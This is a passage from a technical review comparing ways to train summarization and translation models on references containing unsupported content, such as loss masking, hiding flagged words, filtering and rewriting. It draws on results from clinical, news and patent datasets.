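In 2021, Zhou and colleagues studied a case closer to the practical question, using models that translate Chinese patents into English. They had only 870 translated patent sentences, plus millions from law, news and subtitles. They trained a first model on these and used it to translate 2.9 million more patent sentences. They then trained a second model on all the translations, including the first model's mistakes. A detector flagged words in the machine translations that the Chinese source did not support.

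They compared dropping whole sentences with a high loss, leaving only the flagged words out of the loss, and masking the decoder's internal states at the flagged words' positions in every layer. They describe the third treatment as an alternative to adjusting the loss, so the flagged words apparently remained as targets. They also ran each version with random noise in the Chinese sentences, which can make this kind of training work better. BLEU measures word overlap with human translations.

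| Treatment of the machine translations | BLEU | Words flagged in output | BLEU, with noise | Words flagged, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.31 | 10.00% | 19.97 | 12.55% |
| High-loss sentences dropped | 19.91 | 8.26% | 19.37 | 10.06% |
| Flagged words masked from the loss | 20.32 | 6.37% | 21.02 | 7.34% |
| Flagged words hidden in the decoder | 20.57 | 6.38% | 20.64 | 8.70% |

Masking and hiding unsupported words both did better than dropping sentences. The two methods were practically tied without noise, and masking was slightly ahead with noise. If most of the harm came from the words serving as context, hiding them should have had a clear advantage, so this result counts against that possibility.

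The experiment doesn't settle whether a masked word still affects training as context. The hiding was incomplete because it was applied after the step in each layer that attends to the source. In a standard decoder, later words can already attend to the flagged word in the first layer before that step. Nobody tested masking and hiding together, which is the combination the theory supports.

The comparison with dropping sentences isn't a clean test of filtering either, because the sentences were chosen by their loss and the words by the detector. A fair test would have used the detector for both. The flagged-word counts also have the circularity problem described earlier, although the BLEU scores do not. Zhou and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried deleting the flagged words before training. This did worse, which they attribute to the number of ungrammatical sentences it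 produced.

In a second experiment, they added loss masking to already filtered data, Nepali–English and Sinhala–English sentence pairs collected from the web and ranked by quality. Masking flagged words in the best-ranked pairs gave the highest scores so far on that task, 7.4 BLEU for Nepali and 8.11 for Sinhala. With 10 million words of lower-quality Sinhala data, masking raised BLEU from 0.14 to 5.18. For Nepali, scores collapsed with or without masking once the data grew past 2 million words, possibly because many of the pairs did not match at all, and masking can do little for a pair unless part of it matches.

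In summarization, the deletion version of MUFASSA changed the decoder's input as well as the loss. Human raters scored it higher than plain masking, which is consistent with the context argument, but the test was small and the two automatic metrics gave conflicting results.

### Wrong answers that stay in view

Sometimes a wrong word is kept in training because it is useful as context. *Do I Really Know?* trains a model to answer a trivia question, ask and answer a related question, answer the original question again, and then judge whether its two answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the model declines to answer. The researchers kept a training example only if a correct first answer led to agreement or a wrong one led to disagreement, because the model has to read wrong answers to learn to reject them.

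They compared three ways of computing the loss. One masked nothing. Minimal masking removed from the loss only the steps that contained a wrong answer, and span masking removed everything up to and including the last wrong step. With both kinds of masking, the model still read the wrong answers as context. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers on the trivia test; the rest were refusals.

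| Model | No masking, correct / wrong | Minimal masking, correct / wrong | Span masking, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 49.3 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 17.5 | 55.5 / 19.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 70.5 / 6.6 | 74.3 / 9.7 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 46.6 / 11.0 | 50.0 / 13.7 | 52.2 / 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 59.3 / 8.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60.5 / 14.9 | 62.3 / 12.4 | 62.4 / 12.7 |
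| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73.8 / 10.4 | 75.0 / 10.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 44.1 / 6.7 | 52.5 / 14.1 | 51.7 / 10.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 70.8 / 10.1 | 72.0 / 8.8 | 70.9 / 7.2 |

All eight models gave more correct answers with either kind of masking than with none, although the gain from span masking was only 0.1 points for the largest Gemma 3 model. Five of the eight also gave more wrong answers with either kind. For those five, minimal masking raised correct answers by 1.6 to 8.4 points and wrong answers by 0.9 to 7.4 points. Masking mainly made these models answer more often.

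The researchers prefer masking because they also count unnecessary refusals as failures, which is reasonable for trivia. In a summary, though, leaving out a man's age usually does the reader little harm, while inventing one is the error that masking was supposed to prevent.

It is not obvious why training on wrong answers should make a model more cautious, but a model trained to write wrong first answers may produce more of them and then reject them. The experiment can't isolate the effect of wrong answers as context, because all three versions kept those answers in the context. It also has limited relevance to summaries, because an XSum reference never corrects its own mistakes.

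### What each remedy does to the context

The table compares the choices on the Leeds reference, assuming a perfect detector. It shows what happens to "Smith", the word directly after "John".

| Remedy | What the model reads just before predicting "Smith" | Supported words still used as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | "John" | 9 |
| Masking, with flagged words hidden | A placeholder | 9 |
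| Masking, with flagged words marked | "John", marked unreliable | 9 |
| Masking everything from the first unsupported word on | Not trained | 0 |
| Rewriting the reference | The start of the summary | 9 |
| Removing the example | Not trained | 0 |

**Hiding the word** usually means blocking attention to it. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the standard recipe, though for randomly chosen tokens. Before the model converts its attention scores into weights, the program sets the scores for the hidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In an ordinary decoder, this hides "John" from "has" and everything after it, but not from "Smith". The decoder predicts each word from the state it computed for the previous word, so it predicts "Smith" from the state for "John".

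Replacing "John" with a placeholder in the decoder's input solves that problem but creates a new mismatch, because the model is trained to write "Smith" after a placeholder that it will never see in use. Teaching it to open with "Smith" requires deleting "John" from both the input and the targets. That amounts to rewriting the reference, which risks the broken sentences that Zhou and colleagues ran into. Hiding the word this way still looks worth testing, because it needs no more labels than masking does and only a small change to the training code.

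**Marking the word** has the strongest supporting result, but only from pretraining. Yuan and colleagues flag the wrong word but keep it in the loss, so the flag alone would still teach a summarizer to write "John". A summarizer would need both the mask and the flag, which they tested only separately. They cite earlier work on artificial reasoning problems, though, in which masking the wrong steps proved unnecessary once the input marked them as wrong. A flag on "John" can affect only the words after it, whereas Filippova's noise tags can affect every word of a summary. It is unclear how much a flag would help when the unsupported word fits the rest of the sentence, since the model would have less to discount.

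**Masking whatever depends on the word** is appealing in principle, but it is hard to decide what depends on it. "Smith" depends a little on "John", "her" depends almost completely on "a mother of two", and "shop" hardly depends on either. The arc model masks some dependent words by accident. It wrongly flags "Smith", which also stops the summarizer from learning to write the surname after an invented first name. This might be one reason Goyal and Durrett's masking worked as well as it did, though nobody has tested that.

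Masking only the unsupported word also keeps the words that led up to it, as in the Manchester example. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) argues that a hallucination usually starts with the words before it, which can leave the model with no faithful way to continue. In human-annotated machine summaries, the first word of a hallucination had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for other words, which suggests that the model already had few good options.

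A cruder alternative is to mask everything from the first unsupported word onward. If each faulty reference has one unsupported stretch at a random point, on average half of its supported words come after it. If a perfect filter would discard 72 percent of XSum's supported words, as estimated earlier, this rule would discard about 36 percent. It would discard more if unsupported words such as names and ages tend to come early, and for the Leeds reference it would amount to removing the whole example.

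Removing the example stops its unsupported words from affecting training as either targets or context. Masking's main advantage is that it keeps the supported words, but in a reference like the Leeds one, all of those words follow an unsupported name. If the model learns less from them than from words in a clean reference, filtering loses less than the raw count suggests. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that partly wrong sentences are still worth training on, at least in translation with very little data. For a pretrained summarizer with tens of thousands of clean examples left after filtering, the saved words may matter much less.

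## What side-by-side comparisons show about faithfulness and its cost

Most experiments on noisy references compare one or two remedies with ordinary training, and each uses its own dataset and detector, so their gains are hard to rank. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* has the widest comparison. Adams and colleagues tried filtering, masking, loss truncation, noise tags and rewriting on the same hospital records, and scored every model on the same 1,190 hospital stays.

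### Hospital records with almost no clean references

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The references are the narrative sections of discharge summaries, which average 370 tokens and 23.5 sentences. Each source combines the notes from earlier in the stay, on average 29 notes totaling about 7,500 tokens.

A commercial tool found the diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and treatments in the references and the notes. A matching program then compared medical codes and word meanings, so a synonym could count as support. The average reference mentions 50 of these entities, and the notes support 30.

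The researchers also matched each reference sentence with up to five source sentences. They called a reference sentence supported if it had no unsupported entities and scored at least 0.75 on BERTScore precision, which measures how close each of its words is in meaning to some word in the source sentences. By this rule, 59 percent of about a million reference sentences were unsupported. Nearly half of those failed both tests, 38 percent failed only the entity test, and 15 percent failed only the BERTScore test. One example is a reference sentence about staff removing a chest tube "without complications". The notes record the removal but don't mention complications.

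Fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 47,500 references had no unsupported entities. The rest ranged fairly evenly from slightly to badly unsupported, so no natural cutoff separates good references from bad ones.

Programs produced these labels, and nobody checked them by hand on a large scale. Adams (2024) recounts the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, and concedes that shallow word matching may explain some of the apparent noise. Adams also suggests other causes, such as missing notes, events on the day of discharge and facts that staff recorded only in tables.

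The researchers compared these remedies:

- **Filtering.** One filter dropped a pair if less than 75 percent of the reference's words appeared in the source or more than 10 percent of its entities were unsupported. It kept about 6,000 of the 45,000 training pairs. A second filter kept only the 5,700 pairs whose source included an admission note.
- **Masking.** The mask covered only unsupported entities, because the researchers had no arc model for clinical text.
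- **Loss truncation.** After 2,000 ordinary steps, the program skipped the 60 percent of examples with the highest loss.
- **Noise tags.** Following Filippova, the researchers tagged each example by how many of the reference's words appeared in the source.
- **Rewriting.** A model rewrote each unsupported sentence to fit the notes. As a simpler alternative, the researchers replaced each unsupported sentence with the most similar source sentence.

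### Training a model to rewrite references

Nobody had written corrected versions of these references for a model to learn from, so the researchers damaged the 417,000 supported sentences and trained a model to repair them.

The damage came from a model called ReDRESS. In training, a program swapped some of a sentence's entities for related ones and deleted a stretch of words. ReDRESS learned to restore the original from the corrupted sentence, the number of swaps, and a list of related entities that included the missing ones. To make it introduce errors instead, the researchers left the missing entities off the list and overstated the number of swaps by one. ReDRESS then filled the gaps with plausible but wrong entities. About 38 percent of the entities in its output were unsupported, close to the 40 percent in the real references.

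The second model, the reviser, received a damaged sentence with the matching source sentences and learned to produce the original. Some examples instead used an unrelated sentence from the same patient's summary, so the reviser also learned to ignore a sentence it couldn't repair and summarize the notes. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of wrong outputs.

Because some sentences need a small correction and others need a complete rewrite, each training example included two codes, one for the share of the output's words that came from the input sentence and one for the share that came from the notes. The researchers generated ten rewrites of each of the 595,000 unsupported sentences by varying the second code. For the "less abstractive" version of the dataset, they kept the rewrite with the highest BERTScore precision. For the "more abstractive" version, they also penalized long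 copied passages when choosing the rewrite.

The reviser changed the sentence about cough medicine with codeine to say that the patient had a cough and was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she reached the ward. It removed the medicine and added a treatment from the notes. Deletion rules like Wan and Bansal's can't add content. The less abstractive references average 29 entities, of which 97.6 percent, or about 28, are supported. That is nearly as many as the 30 in the originals.

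### Results on the same patients

The main results come from a version of Longformer, a model for long documents, that took up to 10,000 tokens of notes as input. In the table, the entity hallucination rate is the percentage of entities in the summaries that the notes don't support. Entailment is the percentage of summary sentences that an entailment model accepted, and recall is the percentage of the reference's supported entities that the summary included.

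| Training data | Pairs | Entity hallucination rate | Entailment | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45,000 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Noise tags | 45,000 | 36.5 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| Loss truncation | 45,000 at first | 36.3 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Unsupported entities masked | 45,000 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 47.7 |
| Filtered for an admission note | 5,700 | 20.1 | 61.6 | 41.2 |
| Filtered for unsupported content | 6,000 | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
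| Replaced with source sentences | 45,000 | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten, more abstractive | 45,000 | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |
| Rewritten, less abstractive | 45,000 | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |

Filtering for unsupported content halved the hallucination rate, while masking reduced it by only a twelfth. Filtering lowered recall by 1.3 points and masking by 0.5. Rewriting did best on all three measures and was the only method to raise recall by more than a point.

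The researchers repeated the experiment with BART, which reads only 1,024 tokens. They chose those tokens by overlap with the reference, even in testing, which gave BART an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Its hallucination rate fell from 38.9 to 22.9 with filtering, 37.6 with masking and 7.3 with the less abstractive rewriting. Loss truncation and noise tags raised it slightly. However, loss truncation scored higher than masking on entailment, 51.6 to 48.6.

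The remedies can also be combined. When the researchers trained on the pairs with admission notes and started from the reviser's weights instead of BART's, the hallucination rate fell from 25.6 to 23.0 and recall rose from 44.4 to 47.9.

One clinician also rated summaries of ten stays from 1 to 5, which took four days. Consistency here means agreement with the notes.

| Training data | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
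|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Filtered for unsupported content | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Rewritten, more abstractive | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

In one case, the model trained on the original references invented the last four of its six sentences. Filtering more than doubled the consistency score, but fluency fell by 0.6. The filtered model misspelled "equal" and left out a word in one summary, and the researchers blame the small training set.

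Filtering and rewriting are much closer in the clinician's ratings than in the automatic scores. The hallucination rate was 18.4 with filtering and 5.6 with rewriting, but rewriting scored only 0.3 higher on consistency. That is a total of three points over ten summaries, which could easily be chance. Rewriting also had the lowest coherence score. The reviser works on one sentence at a time, so the new sentences may not follow the usual order of problem, diagnosis, treatment and outcome. The clinician did not rate the masked model, so the only evidence on masking comes from automatic scores.

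### How fair the comparison was

The mask covered only unsupported entities, while the filter rejected references with too many unsupported entities or too little shared wording. If a typical entity takes up two tokens, the mask covered about 40 of the 370 tokens in a reference. It left "without complications" as a target whenever the tool didn't count "complications" as an entity, and it had no effect on sentences that failed only the wording test. The filter could remove both problems. A mask covering every unsupported word might have done better.

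In another way, the comparison favored masking. The same matching program chose the masks and measured the hallucination rate, so the masks covered exactly the kind of word that the measure counts. Masking still reduced the rate by only three points, but it improved entailment by 6.6 points.

The models also trained on different amounts of data. Each trained for up to 10,000 steps of 16 examples, which is about 27 passes through 6,000 pairs but three and a half through 45,000. The researchers did not train a model on 6,000 random pairs, although random selection accounted for much of the apparent gain in *mFACE*. The effect of random selection is probably smaller here, because about 40 percent of the entities in a random selection would still be unsupported.

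The admission-note filter selects pairs without looking at the reference, yet 91.5 percent of the entities in the references it kept were supported, compared with 60.4 percent in the full set. Much of the noise in this dataset therefore seems to come from incomplete sources, probably because the doctor read an admission note that the database lacks. Finding the missing notes would repair the affected pairs without removing, masking or rewriting anything.

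Circular evaluation favored rewriting the most. The researchers chose rewrites for the less abstractive version by BERTScore precision and also used BERTScore to evaluate the summarizers. They used the entity matcher both to help decide which sentences to rewrite and to measure the hallucination rate. The entailment scores are better evidence because a separate model produced them.

Much of rewriting's advantage also depended on choosing among ten candidates. Removing the codes and generating only one rewrite per sentence cut the more abstractive version's entailment score from 76.3 to 62.5, barely above filtering's 61.6. Leaving out the wrong outputs used in unlikelihood training lowered the score only to 72.4.

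All of these summarizers were small by current standards. Later in the thesis, Adams fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Zephyr, on about 167,000 hospital stays. They were still highly prone to inventing entities. Adams improved them by choosing the important entities first and planning each sentence around them, but did not use these larger models to repeat the comparison of filtering, masking and rewriting.

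### Why masking did better on XSum

In Goyal and Durrett's experiment on XSum, masking reduced the share of flagged words by about a quarter. Masking did less for hospital summaries in a separate study. The two studies used different measures, but several differences in the data and the masks could explain the smaller effect.

The XSum detector could flag any kind of word, not just entities. In the sentence about cough medicine, the hospital mask would cover the drug names but leave "was given" and "for symptomatic relief of her cough" as targets. The model would still learn to report that the patient was given something, and would then have to name a drug.

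Clean examples were also much scarcer in the hospital data, where fewer than one reference in twenty was free of unsupported entities. In XSum, about a quarter of references have no unsupported words, so a model trained with masking can learn from them what to write in place of unsupported ones. Length may matter too, because an early mistake in a hospital summary stays in the context for hundreds of tokens.

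One difference should instead have made masking more effective in the hospital experiment. Goyal and Durrett's model had already learned to invent details from unmasked XSum references, whereas the hospital models started without any training on noisy hospital summaries. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, for example by using a mask that covers every unsupported word in a long summary.

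### Filtering words or documents in pretraining

Masking did much better in a recent pretraining study. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to keep a language model from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge, such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects that their models were too small to learn.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and compared three treatments of medical text:

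- Document filtering removed every page that a classifier judged to be medical.
- Loss masking kept the page but masked its medical tokens.
- Hiding also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model couldn't read it. (The researchers call this removal.)

The labels for medical tokens came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. A smaller classifier trained on these labels had an F1 of 89.4 for tokens, well above the arc model's score of about 65 to 71 for unsupported words on XSum. The classifier for whole documents scored 94.1.

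Document filtering wasted a lot of text. The classifier judged 18 percent of pages to be medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. It also missed medical passages on other pages, since 77 percent of all pages had at least some medical tokens.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers varied the classifiers' cutoffs so that each removed between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, so it removed the unwanted medical knowledge while preserving more of the biology knowledge.

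The advantage was much larger at 1.8 billion parameters. With medical tokens hidden, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The models with token filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores, but neither method noticeably lowered scores on subjects outside medicine and biology.

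The study also compared masking with hiding by fine-tuning the largest models on medical text and measuring how quickly they recovered the missing knowledge. Recovery took about twice as much text after loss masking as after document filtering, and nearly nine times as much after hiding. This fits the argument that masked words still affect training as context, a possibility that Rathi and Radford also raise. The placeholder did little visible harm to ordinary answers, which is encouraging for hiding unsupported words from a summarizer.

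Two other results may help explain weak results with masking in summarization. When the researchers added random errors to the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made token filtering much less effective, and detectors for unsupported words make many more mistakes than this classifier. Masking that started 40 percent of the way through training was also about ten times less effective than masking from the start, and several summarization experiments began with ordinary training on the noisy references.

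Still, Rathi and Radford's study is weak evidence about faithfulness, because it aimed to remove medical knowledge and so treated medical words as unwanted wherever they appeared. A hospital summarizer must write "codeine" when the notes mention it and leave it out when they don't, so the same word has to be a target in one training example and masked in another. The models in the study were not given a source text, and the tests did not measure whether the output followed one.

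### Whether the gains are only more copying

A summarizer can most easily become more faithful by copying more of its source. *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors were more common in sentences that reworded the source more. A remedy could therefore raise a faithfulness score just by making the model copy more, which is a poor result if the aim is a real summary.

Masking may well make a summarizer copy more words from its source. Goyal and Durrett mention that earlier researchers had used a similar loss to encourage such copying. In Cao and colleagues' MUFASSA experiment, masking raised the share of copied words on XSum by about two points.

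Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a way to separate the two effects. They sorted training pairs by coverage, the percentage of a reference's words that come from the source. They then divided the pairs into four groups and fine-tuned BART on each. The four models copy different amounts without any special method for preventing errors. Plotting their faithfulness against their coverage gives a control curve, and

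effective faithfulness = a model's faithfulness − the curve's value at the same coverage

A positive result means that the model is more faithful than its amount of copying would predict.

The tests used headlines from Gigaword and one-sentence summaries of how-to instructions from WikiHow. For 200 articles per dataset, three people judged whether the source supported each summary. On Gigaword, the most abstractive control model copied 50 percent of its words from the source, and its summaries were judged faithful 72 percent of the time. The other three copied 61, 74 and 87 percent of their words, and their summaries were judged faithful 80, 87 and 89 percent of the time.

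The table compares ordinary training, loss truncation, arc-based masking and a selector. The selector uses a trained classifier to choose the most abstractive summary that it judges faithful from the four control models' outputs. The distances from the curve come from drawing straight lines between the control models. (One of the paper's tables seems to have the two WikiHow columns swapped, so the calculation uses the order that matches its other results.)

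| Model | Gigaword: copied words | Gigaword: faithful | Distance from curve | WikiHow: copied words | WikiHow: faithful | Distance from curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 | 82.8% | 86.9% | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 | 84.9% | 87.8% | −0.9 |
| Arc-based masking | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 | 84.2% | 88.8% | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 | 78.7% | 87.8% | +1.2 |

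Masking scored above the curve only on WikiHow, by 0.3 points, or about two of the 600 verdicts. Loss truncation scored below it on both datasets. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains from these methods come mainly from copying.

Their figures support the narrower conclusion that copying explains little of masking's gain over ordinary training on Gigaword. Masking raised faithfulness by 3.0 points and copying by 2.1 points, but along that part of the curve, 2.1 points of extra copying corresponds to only about 0.4 points of faithfulness. Ordinary training started well below the curve, perhaps partly because of the curve's shape. The curve flattens as copying increases, so a model that mixes heavy copying with free rewording will average below it.

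The stronger criticism is that masking did no better than a much simpler method, which needed no detector, only a count of shared words. The Gigaword control model trained on the second most extractive quarter of the data was slightly more faithful than the masked model (86.7 against 86.3 percent) and copied less. With 200 articles, though, differences of a few points could be chance. The researchers also avoided XSum, where masking had shown its clearest gain, because so many of the dataset's references are unfaithful.

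Summaries can be more faithful without copying more. The researchers used human verdicts to choose the most abstractive faithful output from the four Gigaword models. Of the verdicts on the chosen summaries, 98 percent were "faithful", and the summaries copied 64 percent of their words, compared with 76 percent under ordinary training. At least one model could usually summarize an article faithfully in its own words, so the difficulty was identifying that summary.

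Another problem with the hospital comparison is that its filter for unsupported content selected unusually extractive references. The filter required at least 75 percent of a reference's words to come from the notes, but the average was only 46 percent. The admission-note filter had no such rule and led to the same entailment score, which suggests that the gain didn't depend on choosing references for their wording. But its references probably also shared more words with the source, because the source was more complete.

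Copying doesn't fully explain the gains from rewriting either. Replacing unsupported sentences with source sentences produced references that contained only supported entities and had the most direct copying of any version. Yet the model trained on the less abstractive rewrites scored higher on entailment (83.7 against 78.6) and had a lower hallucination rate. The model trained on copied sentences also picked up headings and long lists of readings from the notes.

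Adams and colleagues also used the reviser to correct finished summaries. Among sentences with similar amounts of copying, the corrected ones were more often entailed, though the gap narrowed as copying increased. The advantage was largest when the researchers chose the best rewrite with the same entailment model that scored it, which is circular, but the corrected sentences also did better without this selection.

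A later study suggests that these automatic scores may favor copied text. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) compares common faithfulness metrics with the judgments of six clinicians, who checked 29 machine-written summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV. Metrics not trained on clinical text matched the clinicians' judgments fairly well, but their scores depended too heavily on how much a summary copied. Metrics adapted to clinical text did better on the more abstractive summaries.

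Copied text can also be wrong. One summary repeated a recommendation word for word from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. The clinicians found mistakes in 18 percent of the medical facts and actions they checked. In 11 percent, details were wrong, in 3 percent, important details were missing, and only 4 percent did not appear in the notes at all. The clinicians judged 57 percent of the wrong details to be critical, meaning the error could harm the patient's treatment.

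An entity matcher would catch mainly the 4 percent. If the MIMIC-III summaries contain a similar mix of errors, a model with an entity hallucination rate of 3.8 percent could still make many mistakes about drugs and conditions that do appear in the notes.
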